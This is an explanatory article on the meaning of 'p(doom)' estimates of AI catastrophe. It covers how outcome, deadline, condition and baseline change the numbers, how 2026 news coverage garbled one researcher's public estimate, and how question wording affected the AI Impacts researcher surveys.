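# What "doom" refers to in estimates of AI catastrophe

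## What a probability of AI doom leaves unsaid

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal term for a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause an extremely bad outcome for humanity. People usually give it as a percentage and seldom say which outcome they mean. Some mean human extinction, while others also include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them, or in which most of the future's potential value is lost.

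The term "p(doom)" developed in the rationalist community, a loose network around the website LessWrong whose members try to express their beliefs as explicit probabilities. Its earliest known appearance is a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted there in May 2009. Tyler asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested that scaring people is good marketing. Tyler's examples were a book by the astronomer Martin Rees and the politician Al Gore, so this early "doom" was not specifically about AI. Rationalists and AI researchers used the term as shorthand, and half as a joke, until 2023. That year OpenAI released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, began to warn the public. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of the term, traces its fame to an open letter that researchers signed in 2023. People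 still use the term. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, posted in August 2026, updates an estimate of 3.38% from about a year earlier.

A p(doom) is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, since there are no past human extinctions to count. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to giving a sports team a 20% chance of winning: someone who thinks so might bet at 4 to 1 against the team even if the two sides have never met. People usually give numbers because, as the explainer notes, "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. A rough number can be enough for some purposes. The post *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking employees of AI companies for theirs, because an answer under 1% and an answer of 80% call for different conversations. One person may also hold two such numbers. In 2024 Hinton put the risk above 50% on his own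 reading of the evidence, and at 10–20% after allowing for what other people think.

The number alone doesn't show what it is a probability of. A complete estimate has to specify six things: the outcome, the time horizon, any condition, the causes that count, the baseline (how much preventive effort the person assumes) and the format of the answer.

### Deadlines, conditions, causes and effort

The time horizon is the date or period by which the outcome must occur to count. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. Other people assume five or ten years, or "this century", which can mean until 2100 or for the next hundred years. A later deadline can only raise the probability of a given outcome or leave it unchanged, since whatever happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. It is easy to compare probabilities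 with different horizons by accident. For example, the campaign group PauseAI publishes a ranking that sets public figures' estimates beside the risks of one trigger pull in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumping, and a shark attack in a given year.

A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens first. In this field the condition is often the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. To answer, a person sets aside every future without HLMI and asks what share of the remaining probability contains the catastrophe. In symbols, with C for the catastrophe and H for HLMI:

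P(C given H) = P(C and H) / P(H)

Suppose two people both think HLMI would have a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, but one gives it a 10% chance of arriving this century and the other 90%. If catastrophe can come only through HLMI, their unconditional figures are 5% and 45%, although they agree about how dangerous HLMI would be and differ only on how likely it is to arrive this century.

A p(doom) may also not specify which causes it counts. A terrorist might use an AI system to design a pathogen, or two states might go to war over who controls the technology, and it is unclear whether either belongs in the estimate. Bengio's 2023 figure of about 20% covered both humans turning AI against humanity and AI doing so by itself. King found that many people stretch the term to include nuclear war and climate change. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick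 Bostrom called estimates of 10–20% for this century fairly typical, counting all sources of danger combined. Hinton gives the same range for AI alone.

The baseline is probably the choice that speakers forget most often. A business-as-usual estimate assumes no added effort to prevent the outcome, while an all-things-considered estimate includes the efforts that the person expects people to make. A reader commenting on *Stop talking about p(doom)* pointed out that the risk might be far lower under effective global regulation than if nobody acts, and complained that a bare number makes the risk look fixed. Two people may both say 5%, one because the machines seem harmless and the other because they seem so dangerous that governments will surely step in. The second person's estimate holds only if governments don't treat the low number as a reason to do less.

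Finally, the answer format can limit which probabilities people can report. A questionnaire may ask for a percentage, odds such as "1 in 10,000", or a choice among preset ranges. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million cannot report that on a scale of whole percentages.

### Which outcomes count as doom

The simplest meaning of "doom" is extinction, in which all humans die, though some forecasting questions also count a fall to a few thousand survivors. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. A takeover may therefore lead to extinction, to disempowerment, or to neither if people regain control.

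Existential catastrophe is the widest of the four terms, and its usual definition comes from Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013) sorted such outcomes into four classes. Humanity may go extinct early. It may survive but stagnate, never reaching "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. It may reach maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reach it in a good form and later ruin its prospects. Permanent rule by machines indifferent to people would probably count as a flawed form of maturity.

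In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers how much loss is "drastic" and who measures it. She starts with the extinction of the human species and finds two faults with that definition. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so only *premature* extinction can be the catastrophe. Second, if other beings with human-like intelligence and sentience took our place, whether evolved descendants or AI, that need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view. The revised definition, premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, is still too narrow because it omits a nuclear war that leaves a remnant of humanity at subsistence level for good, and a dictatorship that advanced technology makes permanent.

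Defining the catastrophe by lost value includes those cases, but then nobody can be certain at the time that one has happened, because the dictatorship might still fall. Helping someone across the road would also count as an existential catastrophe if it led, through a chain of accidents, to tyranny a century later. Most published definitions refer instead to lost "potential", but if potential means the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown has destroyed none of it.

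Greaves settles on expected value, the average of the possible futures' values weighted by their probabilities. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently removes a large fraction of it. Leaving permanence aside, the test is:

(expected value before) − (expected value given the event) > α × [(expected value before) − (expected value given immediate, painless extinction)]

Here α is the "large fraction", and Greaves finds both 50% and 90% reasonable values for it. If immediate extinction is worth 0 and today's prospects are worth 100, a takeover that leaves prospects worth 30 loses 70% of that value, so it is an existential catastrophe at α = 50% but not at α = 90%. Two people could agree on every fact about that takeover and still report different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

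The phrase "given the event" can also be read in two ways, as referring to what the event would cause or to what it would be evidence for. If a dictatorship secretly made itself permanent and the public later found out, the discovery would be terrible news. Under ordinary conditional probability, it would therefore count as a catastrophe in its own right. Greaves avoids this by asking what the event would cause, so that the takeover counts as the catastrophe and the discovery only as evidence of it.

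Most writers on AI risk treat extinction as one kind of existential catastrophe, alongside others that leave people alive. On that usage, a coherent person's probability for extinction cannot exceed their probability for existential catastrophe, given the same time horizon, causes and other assumptions. Cosmos Institute complains that coherence is the only constraint on p(doom), but even that weak constraint rules out some pairs of estimates.

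Whether human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how a speaker regards humanity's successors. Bostrom counts every premature extinction of humanity, but he defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, which can include machines. Someone who expects AI to replace humans and fill the future with worthwhile lives could, on Greaves's definition, rate human extinction as likelier than existential catastrophe. Conversely, if AI systems took nearly the whole reachable universe and left humans a comfortable Solar System, many people would not call it doom, though it plausibly fits Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. A person who expects that future could consistently report 20% for doom and 90% for existential catastrophe. Common usage does not do much to settle the meaning, as *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics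 and Emerging Technologies, observed that writers more often use "existential risk" for extinction alone.

Mass death overlaps with these categories but doesn't match any of them. Forecasters often define a catastrophe by deaths, for example 10% of humans dying within five years. Humanity could recover from that, and Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks expressly excluded recoverable disasters, such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also prevents all later history. Conversely, a permanent loss of control that killed nobody would be an existential catastrophe without meeting any threshold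 of deaths. Even extinction could miss the threshold if it happened slowly enough through falling births.

### One set of beliefs, five answers

Ines, an invented engineer, gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 60% chance of arriving by 2100 and thinks AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe without it. If HLMI arrives, she thinks there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will have made a serious extra effort to prevent such a catastrophe. She puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with that effort and 40% without it. These average to 25% if HLMI arrives, so her overall probability is 60% of 25%, or 15%. Of those 15 percentage points, 5 are for extinction, and 2 of those 5 are for extinction before 2050.

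| Question | What changed | Ines's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2050? | (starting point) | 2% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Time horizon | 5% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | Outcome | 15% |
| Will it do so if HLMI arrives by then? | Condition | 25% |
| Will it do so if HLMI arrives and nobody makes the extra effort? | Baseline | 40% |

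Ines's answer grows twentyfold between the first row and the last, though her beliefs stay the same. A journalist who asked for her p(doom) could print 2%, 15% or 40% and quote her accurately each time. Including nuclear war and engineered pandemics could only raise the figures. If a form offered only multiples of ten, she would have to round her 2% down to zero.

The last row assumes that Ines would infer nothing else from the absence of effort, but in practice she might. If nobody worked on prevention, perhaps the danger had come to look small. Her answer to the conditional question would then be lower than her estimate of the risk that neglect would cause.

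### Reading the answers of a group

A single figure from a survey may be the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) or the mean (their sum divided by their number). If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%. Estimates of AI doom tend to follow this pattern, with many low answers and a smaller number of very high ones. Cosmos Institute quotes a mean of about 14% for surveyed AI researchers; the median of the same answers was 5%. The median is the better guide to a typical respondent, but the mean also reflects how high the minority's estimates are.

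Also, the medians for two separate outcomes can't be added to get the median for "either one". Suppose one person gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 9%, a second gives each 2%, and a third gives extinction 9% and disempowerment 1%. The median is 2% for each outcome, but the three people's totals are 10%, 4% and 10%, so the median for "either one" is 10%. Means can be added, and here the mean is 4% for each outcome and 8% for "either one".

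Comparing two surveys seldom shows why their results differ, because the respondents usually differ as well as the questions. A split-sample test isolates the effect of wording by randomly assigning people from one pool to different versions of a question. The groups should hold much the same beliefs on average, so a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the wording. The samples need to be large, because a few answers near 100% can greatly raise the mean of a small one. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys machine learning researchers, has tried several wordings of its extinction question.

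The meaning of a gap between two groups' answers depends on how the wordings they saw are related. If both wordings describe the same event under the same assumptions, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's phrasing rather than its content. Psychologists have long studied reproducible errors of this general kind, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied their findings to global risks in a draft paper (Yudkowsky 2006). If one wording covers extinction and the other covers extinction or disempowerment, coherent people should give the second a higher number, and a lower one would be a warning sign. Random assignment can show that the wording changed the answers, but not which group's answers are closer to what its members believe, and some members may have had no settled number before they were asked.

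## One public estimate and how it was reported, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why in a thread on the social network X. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had over 150 million views (Fortune, 2026).

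Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), did so in a reply the same night. Hubinger agreed with Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

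A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three and said they were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". But Hubinger's ten-year period ends in 2036, and Marks had included outcomes other than extinction.

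Some critics thought the warnings were marketing. Coxon replied that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such predictions, accepted the posts as evidence of what people at these companies think. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) doubted that they know much about how the world works outside their technical field.

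### What Hubinger specified

Hubinger made clear two of the six parts of a complete estimate: the outcome and the time horizon. The outcome is human extinction. Neither a future in which AI systems rule over living people nor an engineered pandemic that killed 99% of humanity would count. Marcus's main objection is that nobody has explained convincingly how machines would kill every last person, even if they became superintelligent and wanted to take over. Someone who agrees with Marcus could still think a takeover fairly likely while giving extinction a very low probability.

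The wording is slightly ambiguous because "it" literally refers to the claim that AI *could* kill all humans, and AI might become able to do that without ever doing it. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that AI will kill all humans. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the "could" beside the percentage, so readers had to resolve the ambiguity themselves.

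The time horizon is ten years from the post, or September 2036. Hubinger attached no condition, so the figure already allows for the possibility that no dangerous system arrives by then. He considers the risk from existing models low, so his estimate is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. If only superintelligence could cause extinction, and Hubinger gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, an overall risk of 10% would imply a 20% risk once it arrives. With a 90% chance of arrival, the implied risk would be about 11%. His post gave neither the chance of arrival nor the risk after arrival, so readers can't tell from it how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be.

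Hubinger also gave no baseline. His figure has no "if" attached, so it is presumably an all-things-considered estimate. His remark about the lack of a plan may mean he expected little progress, or may have been a separate comment on his employer. He also did not say which causes count. The context suggests AI acting against human wishes, but his words could also cover deliberate misuse by people. Coxon, Hubinger and Anthropic did not answer questions from *Scientific American*, according to Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

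Finally, ">10%" is a lower limit. Hubinger could have had 11% in mind, or 60%.

### How reports changed the estimate

Hall and many other journalists reported the number with its time horizon and its "greater than". Changes to the estimate often appeared in a headline or summary above an accurate quotation.

The most common error was to change the estimate's ten-year horizon to 2030. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's estimate word for word but a few lines later called it a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, made the same error in the title and also credited the estimate to Coxon, although the article itself correctly attributed it to Hubinger and gave the ten-year horizon. The two dates were easy to confuse because Coxon had written "the end of the decade" and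 Hubinger "the next decade", and the two posts usually appeared together. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used "within the decade" under the headline and "within the next decade" in the first paragraph.

Leong (2026) made the opposite mistake in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, which attributed Hubinger's longer horizon to Coxon.

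The change of date matters more than it may seem. Take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% and suppose that the risk is the same in every year. The part of it that falls before the end of 2030, about 4.3 years after the post, is then:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

So a report of "10% by 2030" more than doubles the near-term risk. At the same yearly rate, 10% by 2030 would grow to about 22% by September 2036. The real risk is probably not spread evenly across the years. If the dangerous systems arrive only in the 2030s, the correct figure for 2030 would be close to zero.

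Several headlines also turned "above 10%" into "10%". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a column about whether to bother with a pension, did this and also used the earlier date. Its summary put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent". That fits an estimate of 11% but not one of 40%, and Hubinger's wording allowed for both.

Leanne Maxwell of the local news site SFist added a condition to the claim in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), summarizing it as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". The phrase may be an interpretation of Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan, but he did not make his number depend on that. The added condition makes the figure a business-as-usual estimate, which someone who expects good safeguards could accept while thinking the actual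 risk is tiny. Maxwell reproduced the original post further down the page.

Some reports misattributed Hubinger's estimate. In a PBS NewsHour interview on the website of TPT, a public television station, a journalist paraphrased Hubinger as saying "We think" there is a more than 10% chance. Hubinger had used "we" only for the belief that AI could kill everyone, and "I personally" for the number. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) called the figure "Anthropic's admission". The computer scientist Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treated the employee's forecast as a threat from the company. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* was one of the few reports to point out that the number was Hubinger's own and not an official one.

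### Other estimates in circulation that autumn

On 23 October Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. Turner's outcome and horizon match Hubinger's almost exactly, so readers can compare the two estimates directly, which is rare for public estimates. They don't conflict, since one in three is above 10%.

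Geoffrey Irving's estimate looks similar but has no deadline. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He also wrote that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. The deaths themselves could come later. Someone who gave extinction a 15% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance overall could therefore agree with both Hubinger and Irving. Irving said he was not claiming precision. He chose a number near 50% because several basic disputes about AI remain open, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them in time.

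The figure that circulated for Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. To compare it with Hubinger's, a reader would also need to know how likely Williams thinks it is that neither happens. If he put that chance at 20%, those futures would add 14 percentage points to his overall risk, and if he put it at 90%, they would add 63. The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) left the condition out of its headline, which opened with the claim that humans could face extinction in three years and mentioned regulation only as something that an OpenAI safety expert wanted soon.

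Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, had already given another 70% estimate in a podcast interview released in July. Hamamoto, a columnist for the Japanese company TIMEWELL, noted that many people took it as the probability of human extinction. Kokotajlo meant the probability of a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and he said in the interview that extinction was only one possible outcome.

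In September, Geoffrey Hinton commented on someone else's estimate, telling the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A person could say that while privately believing the risk is 5% or 30%. A month earlier, Hinton had given CNN a range of 10–20% and said that anyone who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A list that gives only that range omits the much higher figure he gave in 2024 as his own reading of the evidence.

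Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the outcome more loosely than anyone else in the group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes his older estimate of a 10–25% chance of events going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Neither phrase mentions deaths. A permanent dictatorship would fit both, and so might a collapse that people recovered from after a century. Amodei's probability of extinction could therefore be far below 10%.

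| Person | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | None stated |
| Turner | One in three | AI kills humanity | October 2036 | None stated |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None stated | None stated |
| Williams | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
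| Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization | None stated | None stated |

Only the first two rows concern the same event over the same period. Sorting the table by percentage would put Williams at the top and Hinton near the bottom, but it wouldn't show who is most worried.

### Published lists

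Shendruk's article defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction and lists five values: above 0% for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; 10–25% for Amodei; 10–30% for Elon Musk; above 80% for Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; and above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Amodei's range doesn't fit this definition because the question he was asked, as Scher and colleagues quote it, was not only about extinction. Altman's value excludes only zero, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's best-known claim, the title of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. If his 95% also assumes that someone builds superintelligence, it should be listed separately from unconditional forecasts.

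Shendruk, like the economist Tim Harford, objects to exchanging such numbers at all. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that made-up numbers would naturally be "all over the place". But some of the spread in her table comes from mixing different questions, and readers can't tell from the table how much. Her more basic objection is that there are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a rate, and that objection does not depend on the spread.

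In the Axios explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Herb Scribner (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. He then lists estimates without saying which definition each one uses. They range from 99.99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Different definitions could hardly account for a gap that wide, so at least some of the disagreement is about the risk itself. Lists like this also tend to give one number per person, even though a person may give different odds for different outcomes. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, reported that board member Paul Christiano gave separate odds for a takeover and for disaster within a year in a single talk.

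Research papers mix the figures too. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who propose a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, place three numbers close together. They cite Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", Amodei's 10–25%, and the 38% of researchers in a 2023 survey who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The 38% is a proportion of people, so it cannot be averaged or ranked with the other two. Scher and colleagues open the next section by calling a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. None of the three numbers is an estimate of extinction alone, though in the introduction they cite other collections of expert opinion for the 10%. The case for a treaty may not depend on whether the risk is extinction or a lesser catastrophe, since they point out that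 the nuclear industry guards against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

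## The AI Impacts surveys: four wordings of one question

The estimates that circulated in September 2026 came from different people answering different questions. In its surveys of AI researchers, AI Impacts separates the effect of wording from differences between respondents by randomly assigning versions of a question. These surveys are also the source of the often-repeated claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

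### Who answered, and when

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022, she and her colleagues invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 responded (17% of those contacted). In October 2023, the team added four more publication venues and offered respondents $50 each, and 2,778 responded (15%). The invitations described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to take part.

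The 2023 results first appeared in a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The peer-reviewed version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out under the same title in October 2025 and also covers the 2022 results. Most questions stayed the same from round to round, but the number of questions about catastrophe grew from one in 2016 to three in 2022 and four in 2023.

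The 2024 results are harder to find. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the method, still listed them as "coming soon" in June 2026, and studies published that year use the 2023 answers for comparison.

A different survey of AI researchers was in the news on 7 November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the survey's respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This opinion about policy can't be converted into a probability, because one person may want a slowdown at a 1% risk while another opposes it at 20%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. That survey didn't offer stopping development as an option,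 so the two results don't show that opinion has shifted.

### The four questions of 2023

All respondents received what can be called the impact question. AI Impacts told them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then asked how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be overall. Respondents divided 100% among five kinds of impact: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The result people quote is the percentage respondents gave to "extremely bad".

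At the end of the survey, each respondent also received one of three further questions at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on", then name a cause, then the word "causing", and then the same outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ as follows:

- In the general question, the cause is "future AI advances" and there is no deadline.
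- In the loss-of-control question, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" and there is no deadline.
- In the 100-year question, the cause is again "future AI advances", and the words "within the next 100 years" follow the outcome.

| Question | Answers | Mean | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ("extremely bad", assuming HLMI) | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |
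| General | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The impact question adds a condition, the loss-of-control question narrows the cause, and the 100-year question sets a time horizon. None of the four specifies a baseline, so respondents had to decide how much preventive effort to expect.

Grace and colleagues describe the last column's shares for the three extinction questions as people who gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but label the same figures "10% or higher" in a chart. The chart label must be right, because the median for the loss-of-control question is exactly 10%. At most half of the respondents can therefore have answered above 10%, and the share in the table is 51%. Many people chose round numbers, so the share who gave strictly more than 10% could be a good deal smaller.

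### What the wording changed

The medians differ little across the four wordings, except for the loss-of-control question. The means vary more, from 9% to 19.4%. Scher and colleagues cite 38%, the lowest of the four shares, in their treaty proposal. Another wording would have given 51%.

The 100-year question produced roughly the expected result, with a mean 1.8 percentage points below that of the general question. That gap could be due to chance, but the drop from 47% to 41% in the share of respondents answering at least 10% is harder to explain by chance. Either way, estimates were only slightly lower with the deadline, so most respondents who expect a catastrophe apparently expect it within a century.

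The impact question is more puzzling because its mean answer, 9%, looks too low next to the general question's 16.2%. The impact question covers only futures with HLMI, and "extremely bad" seems to include at least as much as extinction or severe disempowerment, so its answers should usually be higher.

A respondent could justify such a pair of answers by saying that they expect the danger to come from systems weaker than HLMI, or that some kinds of disempowerment would not be extremely bad. But the format probably matters too, because dividing 100% among five outcomes makes people consider the good ones at the same time, and any probability they give to those can't go to the bad ones. The order may also have had an effect, since respondents answered many other questions about AI, including some about its dangers, before the extinction questions.

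The choice of question also affects whether researchers seem to have become less worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for the impact question fell from 14% to 9%, and the share answering at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The means for the general question (15.7% to 16.2%) and the loss-of-control question (20.5% to 19.4%) changed little. The 2022 samples for the extinction questions were small, at 149 and 162 people. A "mean of 14%" reported without its question and year is ambiguous, because it could refer to the 2022 impact question or the 2023 100-year question.

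Respondents disagreed with each other far more than the wordings did. For the three extinction questions, which AI Impacts assigned at random, the published figures are enough to calculate how much of the total variance (the average squared distance from the overall mean) comes from the choice of wording. With n for the number of answers to each question, m for its mean, s for its standard deviation and M for the overall mean of 16.6%:

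Σ n(m − M)² / [Σ n(m − M)² + Σ ns²] ≈ 8,600 / 1,477,000 ≈ 0.6%

The remaining 99.4% is variation among people who read the same words. Some of that may still come from the wording, if they understood "disempowerment" differently. The calculation also covers only three similar questions about the same outcome. Asking about extinction by itself, which AI Impacts did not do, might have changed the answers much more.

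### Why the narrower question drew higher answers

The general question covers any way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, including an inability to control AI or a war fought with AI-designed weapons. The loss-of-control question covers only the first of these. Answers to the general question should therefore be at least as high, but its median was 5%, compared with 10% for the loss-of-control question. No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions, but random assignment should have made the groups similar.

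The difference is unlikely to be due to luck. The means differ by 3.2 points, and by a rough calculation a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such comparisons. The 2022 survey, which used different and much smaller groups, had the same medians of 5% and 10%, and its means differed by 4.8 points.

The medians are so far apart because people tend to answer in round numbers. If most people near the middle of the group choose either 5% or 10%, a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. In the general question, 47% of respondents answered at least 10%, so the median was 5%. In the loss-of-control question, 51% did, and that difference of about four percentage points was enough to double the median to 10%.

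But rounding cannot explain why the answers went up rather than down. The mean, which depends much less on where the middle person falls, also rose. In both years, the range covering the middle half of the answers widened from 19 to 29 percentage points, which suggests that the higher estimates in particular went up.

A more plausible explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. "Future AI advances" could lead to extinction in many ways, but respondents have to think of them unaided. "Human inability to control" suggests one to them. In other studies, psychologists have found that people sometimes rate a detailed scenario as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, even though adding details can't make a scenario more likely.

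Respondents may also have read "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a given and estimated how likely it is to end in catastrophe. That estimate could reasonably be higher. The cause also nearly includes the outcome, since people who permanently cannot control the most powerful systems around them may already count as disempowered.

The published results can't separate these two explanations. AI Impacts could do so by asking one group about a different cause, such as deliberate misuse, and adding an explicit "if humans cannot control" to the loss-of-control question for another. A higher figure for misuse than for AI advances in general would support the first explanation. Little change in the loss-of-control answers after adding the explicit condition would support the second.

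### How much of the 5% is extinction

The three randomly assigned questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the impact question gives extinction only as an example. A respondent's answer of 5% could therefore refer entirely to extinction or almost entirely to permanent rule by machines. Grace concedes in the FAQ that the survey doesn't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She writes that there is some evidence the fraction is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about outcomes other than extinction.

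She defends the broader wording by saying that AI Impacts wanted to know about any outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity, including ones with survivors. She thinks the difference doesn't matter for many purposes, but points out that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, so a summary that keeps only "extinction" can mislead. The difference would matter to someone who, like Gary Marcus, doubts that machines could kill everyone.

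News reports mostly mentioned extinction and left out disempowerment. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of early January 2024 were all variations on the idea that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The preprint made this mistake easy because Grace and colleagues titled the relevant section "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and captioned their table of results the same way, although each question printed in the table includes disempowerment.

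The headlines also presented the median of 5% as a view that researchers shared, though the middle 90% of answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%.

### The case that the result is robust

Grace and her colleagues claim that most AI researchers in 2023 thought there was a nontrivial chance of extinction or something comparably bad. They don't claim that 5% is an accurate forecast, and they point out that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting and that their predictions of when HLMI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is framed. They base their claim about researchers' opinions on the similarity of the answers across the four questions, survey years, universities and industry, and world regions. Medians for the extinction questions were 5% among people who had studied in North America or Europe and 10% among those who had studied in Asia.

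One of the supporting arguments doesn't quite work. AI Impacts argues in the FAQ that if some respondents put the risk at 5% or more within 100 years, and others say the same about a more specific version of the problem, the whole group must put the general risk at 5% or more. This reasoning is sound for one person with consistent beliefs. But if it held across these groups, the answers to the loss-of-control question would imply a median of at least 10% for the general risk, and the group asked about that risk directly gave 5%. The conclusion holds only because that group's answer did reach 5%.

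A more serious worry is that people concerned about AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. It also points to people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about the topic. Their median answer was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or more.

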